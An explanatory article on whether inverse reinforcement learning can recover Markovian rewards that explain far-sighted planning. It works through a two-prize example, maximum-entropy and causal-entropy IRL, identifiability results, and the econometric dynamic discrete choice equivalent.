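# Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover Markovian rewards that explain non-myopic planning

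## Reading a reward from the choices of a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. In IRL, the data record the agent's choices but not its rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people whose rewards researchers have wanted to infer: workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians deciding on treatments, and expert pilots flying a helicopter.

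Most IRL methods assume that the reward is Markovian, which means it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Yet several of the people on Kang's list are probably planning further ahead. A worker may accept a lower wage now because the job leads to a better one, and a physician may order an unpleasant treatment to improve the patient's health next year. Whether a Markovian reward can describe such people well depends on how a reward turns into behaviour and on what one expects of an explanation.

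### How a reward for single steps produces a plan

Reinforcement learning and IRL both model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is stationary if those probabilities do not depend on time or history.

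Authors write the Markovian reward as R(s), which depends only on the state; r(s,a), which also depends on the action; or r(s,a,s′), which depends on the next state too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that, in a fixed environment, averaging r(s,a,s′) over the possible next states gives an r(s,a) that serves equally well. The averages use the transition probabilities, so this equivalence holds only while those stay the same.

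The agent wants the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts consequences. Some models set the horizon by a number of steps instead. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about six millionths at γ = 0.3. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and counts only the immediate reward.

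Two further quantities do most of the work. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. The action value, Q(s,a), is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the sum running over the next states s′

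V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) among the actions available in s

Although V appears on both sides of the equation, exactly one V satisfies it for any γ below 1. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passing any guess for V through the equation multiplies its distance from the solution by at most γ, so repeated passes converge to the same V from any starting point. A reward and a discount factor together therefore determine every value in the problem.

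The equation also shows why a step-by-step reward is compatible with planning. The reward r(s,a) covers one step, but the agent chooses by Q(s,a), whose second term accounts for everything that follows. Rawat and Rust use chess as their example of a known reward. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and no move before the last earns anything. A strong player will still give up a queen to force mate five moves later, because the position after the sacrifice has the higher V. The foresight comes from the player's calculation, which needs the rules of the game and a γ high enough for the ending to matter. A lecture from McGill (2024) argues for inferring rewards on the grounds that, in tasks that call for planning, the reward is often a much shorter description than the optimal policy. A chess policy has to specify a move for every position, whereas the reward takes only three numbers.

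### The two-prize example

A problem small enough to solve by hand has the same structure. An agent starts in state A and can either go straight to a small prize or pass through an empty state to reach a larger prize.

| State | Reward | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | S or B |
| S (small prize) | 1 | T |
| B (on the way) | 0 | L or T |
| L (large prize) | 3 | T |
| T (end) | 0 | stays in T |

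Every move succeeds. The agent collects a state's reward while it is in that state, so it gets the small prize one step after the choice at A, or the large prize two steps after it. Choosing B means giving up a reward of 1 at the next step for a reward of 3 one step later.

An agent that always takes the best action has an easy decision at γ = 0.9. Seen from A, the large prize is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 and the small one 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it goes to B every time. People and animals are less consistent than that, and the maximum-entropy methods that dominate current IRL assume an entropy-regularised agent instead: one rewarded for randomness as well, so that it takes better actions more often but not always. If the weight on randomness is 1, this agent's behaviour follows two formulas, which both Cao and colleagues and Kang derive:

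chance of action a in state s = exp Q(s,a) ÷ the sum of exp Q(s,a′) over all actions a′ available in s

V(s) = log of that same sum

The natural logarithm replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. Kang shows that the result is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Econometricians derive the same formulas by assuming instead that the agent always takes the action that is best at that moment but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see.

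With γ = 0.9 one solves the example from the end backwards.

- In T there is a single action and no reward, so V(T) = 0. Then V(S) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and V(L) = 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3.
- At B, going to L has Q = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and going to T has Q = 0. The two exponentials are 14.880 and 1, so V(B) = log 15.880 = 2.765. The chance of choosing L is 14.880 ÷ 15.880, or 93.7%.
- At A, going to B has Q = 0.9 × 2.765 = 2.489, and going to S has Q = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The exponentials are 12.04 and 2.46, which makes the chance of choosing B 83.0%.

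The same steps with the same rewards and smaller discount factors give quite different behaviour:

| Discount factor | V(B) | Chance of B at A | Chance of L at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 2.765 | 83.0% | 93.7% |
| γ = 0.3 | 1.241 | 51.8% | 71.1% |
| γ = 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |

A myopic agent with a state-only reward never has a reason to prefer one action to another, which is why the agent in the bottom row does not favor the small prize. Even that prize is one step in the future. While the agent is in A, its reward is 0 whatever it does, and with γ = 0 no later reward counts, so it picks an action at random. The same happens at B.

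In the middle row, where γ = 0.3, the large prize is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.27 from A and the small prize is worth 0.3, so an agent that always took the best action would go to S. The entropy-regularised agent still chooses B slightly more often, because it gets a bonus for randomising between actions, and B offers a further choice while S does not. This bonus makes up about 0.60 of V(B), which is 1.241. An observer would therefore be wrong to infer from the 51.8% that the agent values the large prize above the small one after discounting. The chance of B also does not rise steadily with γ, since at γ = 0.1 it is 49.6%, a little below the coin toss.

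### From the choices back to the reward

An observer sees the agent's choices and has to infer the reward, which we have so far taken as given. Cao and colleagues split this task into two parts. The first is statistical. The observer counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and with enough data the frequencies converge to the policy. In the two-prize example, someone who watched many runs from A could learn the figures 83.0% and 93.7% as precisely as they liked. Further counting doesn't help with the second part, the inverse problem proper, which is to find the reward that produced this policy, given the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the weight on randomness.

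Control theorists were already studying this question in the early 1960s. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Rudolf Kalman with first formulating it, as histories of IRL commonly do, but Richard Bellman had worked on it slightly earlier. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints on the system, asked which criteria lead to that policy, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, then gave a complete analysis for one class of problems: linear systems with a single control variable, a fixed linear control law and quadratic losses. He asked for all the performance indices under which a given law is optimal, since there can be more than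 one.

Control engineers had a practical reason to want the whole family of objectives that a control law serves. Casti (1974) observed in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory* that two control laws may need very different hardware, so a designer would want to use the law that adds the least weight, cost and complexity, and then check which objectives it serves. This approach does not try to identify one true objective behind the controller. Economists, as Cao and colleagues recount, took up the problem in the 1970s to determine people's utility functions from observation, and in 1978 Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version using firms' changing demand for labour.

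Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell then proposed three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Two of them take the agent's entire policy as given, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which is what an observer normally has. They suggested using these methods to learn a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field has worked on ever since, so they chose the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

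Ng and Russell assumed a state-only reward and an agent that always acts optimally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, Oh works through the consequence for planning. The agent picks the action with the largest R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). Since R(s) is the same for every action available in s, the choice depends only on the expected value of the next state. At A in the two-prize example, the agent compares V(S) with V(B). So in the original version of IRL, every choice is evidence about future rewards, and a far-sighted agent is the normal case. If γ were 0, the choices would carry no information about the reward.

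Rewards that depend on the action do not have this property. If r(s,a) can differ between actions, an agent at A may prefer B because of what B leads to or because it likes the step to B, and we cannot tell which from the percentages alone. Cao and colleagues describe the fundamental challenge of IRL as "to disentangle immediate rewards from future rewards", and most of the disagreement about planners stems from this problem.

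IRL has worked at scale despite these problems. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of drivers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It has 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Choosing a route is a small planning task, since the best first turn often leads away from the destination. But better recommendations do not show that the model's parameters describe what drivers care about.

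### Three things that "explain" can mean

A recovered reward may explain an agent in the sense that a planner given the reward acts as the agent did. This is enough for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm ends with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, though they acknowledged that the algorithm may never recover that reward. Imitation sometimes needs no reward at all, since behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to copy the actions directly.

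A more demanding sense is predicting choices after the environment changes. Suppose someone closes the way from B to L, so that B leads only to T. V(B) falls to 0, the action values at A become 0 for B and 0.9 for S, and the γ = 0.9 agent's chance of choosing B drops from 83.0% to 28.9%. An observer who had only copied the old percentages would still predict 83.0%, while one who had the true reward and discount factor would predict 28.9% without seeing any new choices.

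Economists call this general point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when a government changes its policy, so forecasts based on the old rules fail. Rawat and Rust describe a case where copying past behaviour was not an option. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to tax rates Denmark had never tried. Their results, which are only as reliable as the estimated preferences, suggested that a lower tax on cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

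"Better off" already uses the third sense, in which the reward represents what the agent wants. Closing the way to L makes the γ = 0.9 agent worse off, and we can calculate from its reward that V(A) falls from 2.674 to 1.241. A forecast of its choices would not include the size of that loss. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir explicitly distinguished the two purposes, separating apprenticeship learning from problems such as preference elicitation, where the goal is to learn the reward itself. Some people who worry about AI systems have this second purpose in mind. The forum post *IRL in General Environments*, for instance, gives the eventual aim of IRL as understanding human goals.

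These senses run roughly from weaker to stronger, and a reward can satisfy a weaker one while failing a stronger one. A reward that reproduces the 83.0% and the 93.7% perfectly may still give a wrong forecast once the way to L is closed. Even if it forecasts well under the few changes anyone has tried, it may still misrepresent what the agent wants, for example by treating a habit or a mistake as a preference. Several disputes about far-sighted agents become less puzzling once we know which sense each side means.

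There are four main views. One is that a Markovian reward is enough, because the value function V accounts for delayed consequences and an observer who knows the discount factor γ needs nothing else. Others point out that an observer can always explain far-sighted behaviour as myopic, since for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward under which an entropy-regularised agent with γ = 0 behaves identically. A third group objects to Markovian rewards because some goals depend on the order or history of events and need a reward with memory. The fourth view is that the observer must infer the planner along with the reward, because any inference rests on a behavioural model, the assumed rule by which an agent's reward produces its behaviour. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how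 wrong that model can be before it makes the inferred reward wrong too.

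## The view that a Markovian reward is enough

On this view, a planner needs no special kind of reward, because the value function V already accounts for whatever follows each step. Cao and colleagues proved that each policy in a very wide class has a Markovian reward that fits it. Maximum-entropy IRL is a way to find such a reward from data, and researchers have applied it to people who were clearly planning ahead, such as taxi drivers driving to a destination.

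### The soft Bellman equation

The entropy-regularised agent's choice rule comes from a small optimisation problem. In each state s the agent picks a probability m(a) for every action. Its payoff is the average action value plus a bonus for randomness:

Σ m(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ m(a) log m(a)

The bonus is a weight λ times the entropy of the choice, −Σ m(a) log m(a). Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The two-prize example uses λ = 1.

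At the best m, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the payoff. The marginal payoff from probability on action a is Q(s,a) − λ log m(a) − λ, so this has to be the same for every action. That means Q(s,a) − λ log m(a) equals some number c whatever the action, and therefore m(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − c)/λ). Since the probabilities must add up to 1, c has to be λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The payoff is the average of Q(s,a) − λ log m(a), which is c for every action, so c is also the most that the agent can get from s onward. In other words, c is V(s):

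V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), with the sum running over the actions in s

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is still r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). Substituting this Q into the equation for V gives the soft Bellman equation. As λ shrinks towards 0, the log of the sum approaches the largest Q and the agent comes to always take the best action. Kang proves that the soft equation, like the ordinary one, has exactly one solution for any γ below 1.

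Under the formula for π, an action's probability depends on how far its action value falls below V(s). At A in the two-prize example, with γ = 0.9, going to B has an action value of 2.489 and V(A) is 2.674. The shortfall is 0.186, so the probability of going to B is exp(−0.186), the same 83.0% as before.

### A reward for every stationary policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the behaviour:

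r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

With enough data, the observer knows every term on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that V can be any function of the state. For any stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability, any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, and any function v of the state, exactly one Markovian reward makes that policy optimal for the entropy-regularised agent with v as its value function. Replacing V with v in the formula above gives that reward.

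At most one reward can produce the policy with value v, because any such reward must satisfy the rearranged formula. Substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation, with v as the guess for the value function, gives an action value of λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing the action values by λ, exponentiating them and summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the log of this sum by λ returns v(s), so v solves the equation. The equation has only one solution, so v is the true value function for this reward. Cao and colleagues prove this last step directly by looking at the states where the true value function exceeds v by the most and by the least, and showing that discounting forces both gaps to be zero.

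This is the strongest argument for the view. The theorem covers any agent whose behaviour amounts to a fixed probability for each action in each state, however far ahead the agent looks. Explaining why a person makes sacrifices for a reward a hundred steps away takes no more complex a reward function than explaining why another takes whatever reward is nearest.

The two-prize example shows that different choices of v can give different rewards for the same behaviour. If the observer of the γ = 0.9 agent happens to choose the true values, the formula returns the original rewards. If the observer instead raises v(B) by 1, from 2.765 to 3.765, and leaves the other values alone, the formula assigns a reward of −0.9 to the step from A to B and adds 1 to the reward for both actions at B. An agent with these rewards loses 0.9 on entering B and gains 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 after discounting,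 so it acts exactly as before. This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell studied in 1999. Potential shaping adds γ times a function of the next state, minus the same function of the current state, to the reward, and leaves behaviour at that γ unchanged.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. The example has seven possible moves, two from A, two from B and one from each of the other states, so a reward that depends on state and action consists of seven numbers. The policy supplies only two independent percentages. That leaves five free numbers, which are the values of v for the five states. Cao and colleagues also ran the problem numerically with ten states, five actions and γ = 0.95. Starting from six random guesses, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors of about one in ten thousand, but the rewards were wrong.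 Lack of data could not have been the cause, since they had given the program the exact policy and transition probabilities.

This freedom doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour, but it makes the theorem weaker evidence about planning than it may seem. A fitting reward exists for every policy in the class, including policies that no sensible planner would follow, so finding such a reward does not confirm that the agent was planning. If v is set to 0 everywhere, a myopic agent with the resulting reward would behave the same way. A good fit also doesn't show that the observer has the right γ. Someone who wrongly assumed γ = 0.5 for the γ = 0.9 agent would still find a reward that fits perfectly, because the theorem holds for any γ below 1.

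The theorem's conditions also exclude some agents. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that never takes certain actions, because the formula would need the logarithm of zero. It also doesn't cover an agent whose choices depend on how it reached a state, unless the state records the relevant history. A deadline can also violate the conditions, since a person with two days left may act differently from the same person with two weeks left. Cao and colleagues show that their construction still works for a finite number of steps if the reward can change over time. If the reward has to stay the same, some policies have no reward that fits.

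The theorem requires a reward that can depend on the action, because a state-only reward cannot always explain an agent's behavior. If two doors lead to the same room and an agent uses the left one 90% of the time, a state-only reward gives both doors the same action value, so it predicts 50% whatever the agent's horizon. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a state-only reward exists only if one set of values for the next states accounts for every observed preference between actions. The two-prize agent meets this condition because each of its choices leads to a different state.

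### Maximum-entropy IRL

An observer rarely has the complete policy. More often, the observer has some recorded demonstrations and too many states to treat one by one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) proposes a method for this situation that works with whole paths instead of single choices.

The observer first describes each state by a list of features, such as the type and speed limit of a road, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A path's feature counts are the features summed over the states it visits, and its reward is the weights θ times these counts. The observer then looks for a probability distribution over paths whose expected feature counts equal the average counts in the demonstrations. This is a sensible target because Abbeel and Ng had already shown that two behaviours with the same expected counts earn the same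 expected reward, whatever the weights, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features.

Many distributions match the counts, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences between paths beyond those that the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

P(path) = exp(θ · feature counts of the path) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all paths. Two paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

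The observer finds the weights by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights, is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts predicted under the current weights. If demonstrators visit some kind of state more often than predicted, the weight for that kind of state goes up. At the maximum, the two sets of counts are equal. Listing every path is impractical in a large problem, so the algorithm works backwards from the end, computing for each state the total weight of the paths that continue from it. It uses these totals to calculate the probability of each action, then works forwards to predict how often the agent visits each state.

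The two-prize example has only three paths. Without discounting, going to S earns 1, going through B to L earns 3, and going through B straight to T earns nothing. The method weights them e, e³ and 1, or 2.718, 20.086 and 1. Two of the paths pass through B, so the probability of choosing B at A is 21.086 ÷ 23.804, or 88.6%.

Suppose the observer sees many runs from this agent and knows only that S and L may carry rewards. The agent reaches S in 11.4% of runs and L in 84.4%, and in the remaining 4.2% it goes through B and collects nothing. With both weights starting at zero, the model gives each path a probability of one third, so the first gradient step raises the weight on L and lowers the weight on S. Once the model assigns enough probability to L, the weight on S rises again. The weights settle at 1 for S and 3 for L, so the method has recovered a state-only reward from a far-sighted agent.

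It succeeds because the observer allowed only two rewards to vary. If B could also carry a reward, adding 1 to both B and S would raise the returns of all three paths by the same amount and leave every prediction unchanged. The choice of features therefore resolves much of the ambiguity that the data cannot, and the recovered reward depends on whether the observer chose them well.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions. Negative rewards stop once a driver arrives, and 22 features describe the roads and turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

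| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

This result matters here mainly because a single set of weights served every destination. Each destination creates a different planning problem with a different V, and a driver may turn left at a junction on one trip and right on the next. The planning calculation turned the same road costs into different routes, which goes beyond copying observed choices. However, the researchers supplied the destinations, so the method did not have to infer them. It also beat the fastest-route model by only about six percentage points on average distance, and nearly half of its predicted routes missed the 90% mark.

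The action-based model in the table is also a planner, but it treats the future differently from the path model. It gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share the first road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path model gives each route a third, because in that model a state is worth more if it has several good continuations, as in the soft Bellman equation.

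### When outcomes depend on chance

In the taxi model, a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. Many planning problems have less certain outcomes, and the 2008 formula does not handle them well.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it, an approximation they justified by assuming that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour. The sure reward has a weight of e¹, or 2.718. Winning the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵, or 14.841, and losing it has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰, or 0.9. The gamble therefore has 15.741 of the total weight of 18.460, so under this formula the agent takes it 85% of the time.

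The formula averages exponentials, so a rare large prize dominates the average. Its agent values the gamble the same as a sure reward of log 15.741, or 2.76. In the path distribution, 94% of the gambles win although the true chance is 10%, as if the agent could partly control the outcome. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) interprets the model as selecting, among the distributions that match the feature counts, the one closest to the environment's natural dynamics. This makes the mismatch less surprising, because the closest distribution may still differ from the real odds.

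Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the problem by switching to causal entropy, a measure that researchers had already used to study communication channels with feedback. Causal entropy is the sum, over time, of the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions up to that point, because future chance events cannot influence an agent's action. The method maximises this quantity while matching the feature counts and keeping the transition probabilities fixed. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed the principle at length and extended it to games.

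The solution has a familiar form:

log Z(s,a) = θ · f(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) log Z(s′)

log Z(s) = log Σ Z(s,a), with the sum running over the actions in s

Here f(s,a) is the list of features. If we write Q for log Z(s,a) and V for log Z(s), these are the soft Bellman equations with λ = 1 and no discounting. The equations now average values over next states, not their exponentials. In the example, the gamble has a value of 0.5 and so a weight of e^0.5, or 1.649, against 2.718 for the sure reward. The agent therefore takes the gamble 38% of the time.

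The difference affects the inferred reward as well as the predictions. Suppose the agent follows the causal-entropy rule, and an observer who knows the odds and the sure reward uses the 2008 formula to infer the size of the prize. From the 38%, the observer would infer a prize of about 2.0, when the true figure is 5, and so would conclude that the agent values the large, uncertain reward much less than it does.

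Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that, given the feature counts and transition probabilities, the maximum causal entropy distribution minimises the worst-case log loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Measured by the original cost, the best controller for the recovered cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, while maximum-margin planning did poorly. The test favoured the method because the original cost had the same quadratic form that the method assumed.

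*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists the 2008 method's handling of stochastic environments as one of its main theoretical drawbacks and presents causal entropy as the remedy. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes causal-entropy IRL as the most popular formulation of IRL. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the older path distribution, with transition probabilities added for stochastic environments.

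Recent theory also supports the causal-entropy approach as a statistical procedure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of fitting a reward. One maximises the likelihood of the observed actions. The other, which underlies causal-entropy IRL, minimises how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy, counting the entropy bonus. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, and also with limited data if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, chance outcomes in the recorded runs make the methods differ, and only the causal-entropy problem is guaranteed to remain convex, so that any local optimum is also a global one.

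For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks as one over the number of demonstrations. This holds even if no reward in the chosen family fits the expert exactly, but the estimate then approaches the best fit within that family, which may not be the expert's reward. The error also excludes differences in the weights that don't affect behaviour. More demonstrations therefore cannot make up for badly chosen features or distinguish between rewards that fit equally well.

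### The same model in econometrics

Dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of IRL, assumes that choices depend on temporary influences the observer cannot see, whereas maximum-entropy IRL assumes a bonus for randomness. It models these influences as a random shock to each action's reward, and the agent sees the shocks before choosing. In the logit version, the shocks are independent across actions and dates and follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which is bell-like with a longer upper tail.

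If each action has value Q(s,a) plus a Gumbel shock with mean zero and unit scale, the probability that action a has the highest total is exp Q(s,a) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all actions. The expected value of the highest total is the logarithm of that sum. These are the choice rule and the value function of the entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1. Kang proves that, for the same reward and discount factor, both models give the same action values, policy and distribution of observed trajectories, so no one could tell them apart from a record of states and actions, however long.

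The models do differ in the meaning of V. In the two-prize example with γ = 0.3, the entropy bonus supplied about 0.60 of V(B). An economist would interpret the same 0.60 as the average shock attached to the action the agent chooses, which is the benefit of having two options when tastes vary from moment to moment. An observer who wants to know how well off the agent is would have to decide whether to count it.

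The equivalence helps the case that a Markovian reward is enough because it brings in decades of work on modelling far-sighted people. Economists have used such models to study choices such as careers and car ownership, always accounting for future rewards through the value function V. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that recursive logit, a model in which travellers choose a route one road at a time, uses the same soft Bellman recursion.

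Tran and colleagues warn, however, that the state must contain everything the traveller uses in later decisions, and habits, remembered plans or private information can violate this. Independent shocks are also a substantial assumption, because influences the observer cannot see can persist from one choice to the next. A driver who is in a hurry today, for example, will probably be in a hurry at every junction. If a model has fresh shocks at each step, the recovered reward may then include the effect of a lasting mood.

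### Do these methods assume a myopic demonstrator?

After writing down the path distribution, Cao and colleagues conclude that "many IRL methods make the tacit assumption that the demonstrator agent is myopic". If this held in general, it would undercut much of the evidence above.

They compare two formulas for a path's probability. In the 2008 model, it is the product of exp r(s,a) for each step, the transition probabilities and a constant. For an entropy-regularised agent, it is the product of the action probabilities π(a|s) and the same transition probabilities. Matching the factors one by one makes π(a|s) proportional to exp r(s,a), which is how an agent with γ = 0 and λ = 1 would choose.

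However, the products can be equal even when their individual factors differ. In the two-prize example, the reward at A is 0 for both actions, so a myopic agent would choose B half the time. The path model gives B a probability of 88.6%. An undiscounted entropy-regularised agent chooses B with the same probability, since V(B) is log 21.086, or 3.049, and the value of going to S is 1. So the 2008 model describes an agent that looks ahead and counts late rewards as fully as early ones.

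The agreement follows from the form of the action probabilities. With no discounting and deterministic transitions, the logarithm of each action probability is r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When these terms are added along a path, the V of each intermediate state cancels, leaving the path's total reward minus V at the start state, which equals log Z. So, apart from Z, the probability of a whole path depends only on the rewards along it, even though each choice depends on the future through V.

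Cao and colleagues accept this in the appendix their remark refers to, where they write that the path model is consistent with their entropy-regularised agent when transitions are deterministic but differs from it when they are stochastic. In stochastic problems, the cancellation is incomplete. Each step leaves a term equal to the difference between the value of the state the agent reached and the value it could expect, and the 2008 formula omits this term.

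In the appendix, an observer then fits the path formula to such an agent, using a reward that may vary freely with the time, the state and the action. The reward that fits perfectly is Q(s,a) − V(s), up to a constant at each time. With λ = 1 this is the log-policy reward, which gives each action the logarithm of its observed probability. It equals the true reward only if V is the same in every state at a given time. In the gamble example, the fitted reward is log 0.378, or −0.97, for gambling and log 0.622, or −0.47, for playing safe. Winning 5 and winning nothing receive the same reward, because any difference would distort the 10% chance of a win. The observer would conclude that the agent mildly dislikes the act of gambling and does not care about the prize.

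The remark is therefore right about flexible rewards fitted with the 2008 formula when chance matters, but not about maximum-entropy IRL in general. Under deterministic transitions, the agent's true reward fits the path formula as well as any other. The same holds for the causal-entropy version when transitions are random, provided that the agent behaves as the model assumes. But in both cases, if the observer lets the reward vary freely with the state and the action, the log-policy reward fits equally well, and under that reward the agent has no need to look ahead.

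## The view that far-sighted behaviour can always be explained as myopic

The second view is based on the fact that a log-policy reward exists for every entropy-regularised agent, however far ahead the agent really plans. On this view people may still plan, but an observer cannot tell this from their choices if a myopic agent with a different reward would make every choice with the same probability.

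### A reward that leaves nothing to plan for

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues lets the observer pick any value function v, and the simplest choice is v = 0 in every state. Both value terms then drop out of the formula for the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

By the theorem, every state has value 0 under this reward. The discount factor has no effect because it only multiplies zero, so the reward produces the same policy at γ = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.

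For the γ = 0.9 agent in the two-prize example, the log-policy reward looks nothing like the original:

| Move | Original reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | −0.186 |
| A to S | 0 | −1.774 |
| B to L | 0 | −0.065 |
| B to T | 0 | −2.765 |
| S to T | 1 | 0 |
| L to T | 3 | 0 |
| T to T | 0 | 0 |

Neither prize appears in this reward. On this account the agent goes to B because the step to S carries a larger penalty, and the penalties would be the same if no large prize existed. At A the agent's average reward is −0.455, and its entropy bonus for choosing 83.0% to 17.0% is 0.455. The two cancel here and in every other state, so the agent has no reason to prefer reaching one state over another.

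Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator", and it only restates the observed choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the point precise for problems with a finite number of steps. Causal-entropy IRL over log-policy rewards leaves the reward so free that it gives the same answer as maximum-likelihood imitation, which is behavioural cloning. This holds with limited or unlimited data, even if transitions are random.

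A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate can also be explained as myopic, provided the player is slightly random. A myopic player with a suitable reward for that move in that position would play it just as often. That reward would take far longer to write down than the three numbers that specify the planner's reward. Most people would reasonably prefer the shorter explanation, but they bring that preference to the games rather than learning it from them. Without some restriction on the reward, such as letting it depend on the state alone, one policy in one environment cannot show whether the agent looks ahead.

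### Diverting the road to B

The log-policy reward reproduces the agent's behaviour, but it can mispredict that behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the road from A now leads straight to T instead of B. The true agent takes this road 28.9% of the time, the same as when the way from B to L was closed. The log-policy reward is still −0.186 for the road and −1.774 for the step to S, and the states they lead to are still worth 0, so the predicted share stays at 83.0%. Changing the assumed discount factor does not correct the prediction.

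The log-policy reward for taking the road is −0.186, which equals 0.9 × 2.765 − 2.674, the discounted value of B minus the value of A. The reward goes wrong because it still includes the value of B when the road no longer leads there.

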